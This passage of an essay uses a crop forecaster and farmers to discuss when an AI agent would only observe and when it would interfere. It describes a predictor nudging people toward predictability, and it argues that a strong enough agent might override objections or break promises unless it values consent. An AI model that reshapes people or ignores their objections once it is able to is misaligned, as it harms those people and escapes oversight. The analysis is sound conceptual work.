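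Demski described how the world could become more regular without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a farmer asks the forecaster every year which crop the farmer will plant, and usually follows the answer. The farmer's behaviour becomes slightly more predictable, the forecaster learns the new pattern, and its next answer is easier to follow. After enough years, the farmer may plant the same crop every season.

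### When an agent would keep watching

An agent has the most durable reason to observe if it wants to know what this particular world does when nobody interferes. Interfering would destroy what it wants to study, and no simulation could fully substitute for the real world, however few resources it used. An agent that wants information in general has a weaker reason, because it will turn to experiments or simulations if it can learn more from them with the same resources. An agent that wants accurate predictions has a weaker reason still, because it gains from anything that makes its subject simpler and therefore easier to predict.

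Agents with these other goals might still only watch, as long as interfering has drawbacks for them. The forecaster may leave the farmers alone because they would object, or because it has promised to. But this protects the farmers only while those drawbacks last. If the agent becomes strong enough to ignore objections, the farmers remain protected only if it values their consent or its own promise. Likewise, if the valley is safe because nobody can copy it well, it becomes less safe as copying improves.

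A perfectly passive observer would also be useless to the government that built it. If it predicted a famine, it would have to withhold the forecast, because a warning could lead the government to import grain and change the outcome.
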